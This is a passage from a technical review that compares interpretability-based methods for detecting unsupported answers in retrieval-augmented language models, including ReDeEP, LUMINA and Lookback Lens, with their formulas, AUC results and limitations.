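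They interpret this as the model using its knowledge to confirm what it read. That is possible, but the model could not have learned the citation number in training, because "2" refers to whichever document comes second in this prompt. The feed-forward layers are probably doing some other work at that token, such as processing information that attention has moved there. ReDeEP also averages over whole answers and measures something different, so the two results can both be correct. But they show that strong feed-forward activity isn't a general sign of error.

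Dassen and colleagues also measured the cosine between the vectors that attention and the feed-forward layer add. In the 3B model, correct citations were associated with vectors that pointed in similar directions. In the 8B model, the two vectors were closer to perpendicular. The data are limited, with 93 wrong citations for the 3B model and 107 for the 8B model. Dassen and colleagues also object that ReDeEP's context score covers the whole prompt, including the instructions, though Sun and colleagues' formula selects only document tokens.

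### How well ReDeEP detects unsupported answers

Sun and colleagues compared ReDeEP with about 15 other methods on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), a smaller set of tasks with accurate documents. Some of the other methods read internal vectors, some measure uncertainty, and some ask another language model to check the answer. The table gives AUC:

| Model and dataset | Best other method | ReDeEP, tokens | ReDeEP, chunks |
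|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth | 0.729 | 0.733 | 0.746 |
| Llama-2-13B, RAGTruth | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.824 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth | 0.709 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.795 |
| Llama-2-13B, Dolly | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.735 |

The better version of ReDeEP scores highest in every row, but its lead on RAGTruth is only 0.016 to 0.043. The comparison for Llama-2-13B is also less reliable than it looks, because four of the other methods have the same figures for the 7B and 13B models. The matching figures are probably a copying error, since the two models wrote different answers.

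Most of the token version's success on RAGTruth comes from the context score. For Llama-2-13B, the AUC was 0.804 with the context score alone, 0.721 with the parametric score alone, and 0.818 with both. The parametric score helps more in the chunk version, where adding it raised this model's AUC from 0.723 to 0.824. Llama-3-8B was an exception on Dolly, where its parametric score alone reached 0.733 in the chunk version, almost as high as the full method.

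When Yeh and colleagues reran ReDeEP, its main results on RAGTruth were similar to the original ones, with AUCs of 0.727 for Llama-2-7B, 0.806 for Llama-2-13B and 0.750 for Llama-3-8B. The baseline scores differ much more between the two papers. Length-normalised entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, had an AUC of 0.591 for Llama-2-13B in Sun and colleagues' table but 0.768 in Yeh and colleagues'.

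### LUMINA

Yeh and colleagues object that Sun and colleagues tested whether their scores are related to hallucination, but not whether the scores measure the use of context and memory. Yeh and colleagues' method, LUMINA, also has two scores, and neither requires choosing attention heads or layers.

For the context score, LUMINA runs the model once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and compares the next-token probabilities. With the similarity measure that Yeh and colleagues chose, the score simplifies to

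$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac12\lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'}\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the average of all token embeddings, each scaled to length 1 and weighted by the token's probability given the retrieved documents. $\mu_{d'}$ is the same average given the random documents. Suppose Paris and Rome are the only candidates and have perpendicular embeddings. The score is then the squared change in the probability of Paris when the retrieved documents replace the random ones. If the model hasn't memorized the fact, and the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.99, the score is 0.24. If the model has memorized the fact, and the probability rises only from 0.95 to 0.99, the score is 0.0016.

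The score therefore measures whether the model needed the documents to answer. A model could copy "Paris" from the passage in both cases and still score near zero on the familiar fact, because it can answer from memory when the passage is removed.

LUMINA's knowledge score measures how late the model settles on its top word. At each layer, the logit lens gives that word a probability, and the score adds up how far this falls short of the final probability:

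$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l\,\big(1 - \min(p_l/p_L,\,1)\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{L-1} l/H_l}$$

Here $p_l$ is the word's probability at layer $l$, $p_L$ is its final probability, and $H_l$ is the entropy at layer $l$, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. A word that becomes likely only in the last layers has a high score. Yeh and colleagues interpret a high score as the model adding more of its own knowledge. But a model can also settle on a word in late layers when it uses the passage, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

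Yeh and colleagues checked the scores by testing four predictions, including that the context score should be higher with documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. All four held in four models ($p < 0.001$), which is more validation than ReDeEP had. But each test used more than 65,000 tokens, so even tiny differences would be statistically significant. For Mistral-7B, the difference between summaries and question answering had a $t$-statistic of 6.2. If the two groups had about 32,500 tokens each, their means differed by only 0.05 standard deviations, far too little to classify individual tokens.

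The second dataset in the table below, HalluRAG, contains questions about Wikipedia text with labels from GPT-4o. The figures are AUC in Yeh and colleagues' tests:

| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | LUMINA | Entropy | HalluRAG: ReDeEP | LUMINA | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.727 | 0.765 | 0.696 | 0.677 | 0.915 | 0.910 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.806 | 0.857 | 0.768 | 0.765 | 0.917 | 0.783 |
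| Llama-3-8B | 0.750 | 0.745 | 0.707 | – | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.761 | 0.787 | 0.990 | 0.919 |

LUMINA does much better than ReDeEP on HalluRAG, but the AUCs are imprecise. The paper's precision and recall figures are consistent with a test set of only 79 answers per model, 10 to 20 of them hallucinated. For Llama-2-7B, plain entropy did almost as well as LUMINA, although it doesn't try to separate memory from context.

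LUMINA's errors show that identifying where an answer came from is different from judging whether the documents support it. Yeh and colleagues read through false alarms and found that many involved documents that were irrelevant or too vague to answer the question. The model then said it couldn't answer or drew on its own knowledge. When the model drew on its own knowledge, LUMINA may have identified the source correctly, but this counted as an error because the annotators had not marked the answer as a hallucination. When GPT-5 sorted 50 false alarms by cause, it attributed 24 per cent to poor documents and 32 per cent to wrong labels.

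GPT-5 attributed 64 per cent of missed hallucinations to summaries, whose scores were generally low because most of the text followed the documents. A single AUC over several tasks can therefore be high if one task has both higher scores and more hallucinations, even if the score can't separate good from bad answers within any task. Yeh and colleagues suggest evaluating each task separately.

### Attention alone

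Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use only attention weights. For each head, they compare the average attention per context token with the average per token of the answer so far:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{A(\text{context})}{A(\text{context}) + A(\text{new})}$$

If 100 context tokens share 60 per cent of a head's attention and 10 answer tokens share the rest, the average attention per token is 0.006 for the context and 0.04 for the answer. The ratio of the context average to the sum of the two averages is then 0.13. If the answer grows to 40 tokens and the split stays the same, the ratio rises to 0.375. The ratio therefore depends on the answer's length as well as on where the model attends.

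A logistic regression combines the ratios from all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-chat. It can give some heads positive weights and others negative ones, which matters because some heads attend to a word in order to suppress it. Chuang and colleagues trained the regression on GPT-4o's labels for answers to questions and summaries of news articles. They compared it with a classifier that reads the residual stream at layer 28. The table gives AUC for detectors trained on questions:

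| Input | Questions, marked spans | Summaries, marked spans | Questions, 8-token windows | Summaries, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ratios | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.871 | 0.661 |
| Residual stream | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.973 | 0.577 |

In the first two columns of results, the detector is given the start and end of each hallucinated span. It wouldn't have this information in use, so the test on windows is more realistic. In that test, both detectors did well on the task they were trained on but poorly on the other. The detector based on attention ratios transferred somewhat better, and Chuang and colleagues reasonably infer that the residual-stream classifier overfits its training task.

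They also applied the detector to Llama-2-13B-chat without retraining it. Because that model has 1,600 heads, more than the 7B model, they first fitted a linear map from its ratios to those of the 7B model. On questions with marked spans, the transferred detector had an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for a detector trained on the 13B model itself.

Chuang and colleagues used the detector to improve answers. The 7B model generated eight candidates for each stretch of eight tokens, and they kept the one the detector scored best. The share of correct summaries on a new dataset rose from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. A text-based entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, did about as well, at 59.0 per cent, without access to attention.

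### Can a small model stand in for the generator?

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) computed ReDeEP's two types of score on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to check a different model's answers. They generated answers to 3,000 questions about companies' financial reports and labelled them with LettuceDetect, an existing text-based detector. They kept only the 1,852 answers for which at least one of two other language models agreed with the label. They then trained a support vector classifier to predict the label of each sentence-like span from 341 of the scores.

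The classifier's F1 was 74.7 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B's own answers and 75.4 per cent on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether each answer was faithful, it scored 84.4 and 76.9 per cent. Asking Qwen3-0.6B the same question gave only 31.5 and 44.8 per cent, so the small model's internal scores contain much more information about faithfulness than its direct answers. But more than a third of the classifier's warnings were wrong. Filtering out answers on which the judges disagreed with LettuceDetect probably also raised the scores.

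In one example from their data, the model calculates a growth rate by dividing 2,161 by 10,327 and gives 20.7 per cent instead of 20.9. LettuceDetect marked the calculation as a hallucination. Nothing suggests that the model remembered the company's growth rate, so a classifier trained on labels like this learns to detect bad arithmetic as well as recall.

Tan and colleagues assume that a grounded answer should make any model rely more on the documents than on memory, so that one model's scores can be used to judge another's answer. This may work for checking whether the documents support an answer, but it can't determine whether the generator copied the answer from them or recalled it from memory. Suppose one generator copies "Paris" from the passage, and another ignores the passage and recalls "Paris". If their prompts and answers are identical, the small model receives the same text and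 computes the same scores for both. Rerunning the original generator on its own answer, by contrast, reproduces the activity that led to each token.

Stand-in models are still good at detecting unsupported text. In Yeh and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B's answers, Llama-2-7B did about as well as Llama-3-8B or better. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of seven models as they processed RAGTruth answers. All of them beat ReDeEP's published AUC for Llama-2-7B, by 6.5 to 10.3 percentage points. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.822, slightly higher than one with 8 billion. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses the hidden states of an observer model, whichever model wrote the answer.

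If a model that had no part in writing an answer can predict the labels in the RAGTruth benchmark better than the generator's own scores can, then a detector can reach a high AUC on RAGTruth without measuring the generator's pathways. ReDeEP and LUMINA might still measure those pathways, but their detection results can't establish that they do.

### Transfer to other models and documents

ReDeEP needs new settings for each model and dataset. The chunk version used three heads and four feed-forward layers for Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, but seven heads and three layers for the same model on Dolly. For Llama-2-13B, the best weight on the context score was 1.8 on one dataset and 0.2 on the other. Tan and colleagues found no correlation between copying behaviour and context scores in Qwen3-0.6B, so they used all heads. Copying behaviour may therefore be a poor way to choose heads outside the Llama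 models.

LUMINA is less sensitive. Weighting its two scores equally was the best setting or close to it in all four models. Its results also changed little when Yeh and colleagues removed up to 30 per cent of the sentences from the documents, except in Llama-2-13B.

Changing how the context relates to the model's memory has a larger effect on detection. *RAGognizer* (2026) trained a detector on answers that had to follow the supplied text. Its AUC was 0.938 when the text contradicted the model's memory but 0.693 when there was no text. Artificial errors can also make a detector look better than it is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier that reached an F1 of 99.6 per cent on answers from a model told to hallucinate, but only 66 to 69 per cent on natural hallucinations. They also found that asking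 a language model to judge the answer was competitive with specialised detectors.

ReDeEP's warnings would also be less reliable for a model that rarely hallucinates. In Yeh and colleagues' rerun on Llama-2-7B, about half of the answers were hallucinated, and 69 per cent of ReDeEP's warnings were correct at its best threshold. If ReDeEP had the same error rates on a model that hallucinated as rarely as GPT-4 does on RAGTruth's questions, only about one warning in eleven would be correct.

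### Cost and access to weights

Scores of this kind take little time to compute for short answers. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, Yeh and colleagues measured 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per answer for LUMINA and 0.72 to 1.17 seconds for ReDeEP. LUMINA is faster although it runs the model twice, probably because ReDeEP stores every attention map and applies the logit lens twice per layer. Tan and colleagues needed 42 seconds per example on a smaller chip, with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters, because they computed the scores for every head and layer. They suggest that scoring only the late layers might be enough.

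Long documents are harder to score because their attention maps take up much more memory. Each map has one entry for every pair of tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the map's size. For a model with 1,024 heads and two bytes per entry, storing all the maps for 4,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues report that the documents for RAGTruth's questions average about 1,300 characters, while those in their own benchmark average 9,300 and reach 94,000.

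All these methods also need the model's internal vectors or attention weights, which companies that sell access to a closed model don't usually provide. LUMINA's context score needs only token embeddings and output probabilities, but its knowledge score needs vectors from every layer. The company could compute the scores itself. Its customers can run an open model as a stand-in, which helps them find unsupported text but not the source of the answer.

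Customers can also test for recall by choosing the questions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are verifiably missing from the system's documents. A correct answer therefore comes from memory or a lucky guess. The test requires no access to the model's weights and, unlike ordinary accuracy scores, counts a correct answer from memory as a failure of grounding. It measures how often a system falls back on memory when its documents lack the answer, but it can't identify the source when the answer is in both the documents and the model's memory.
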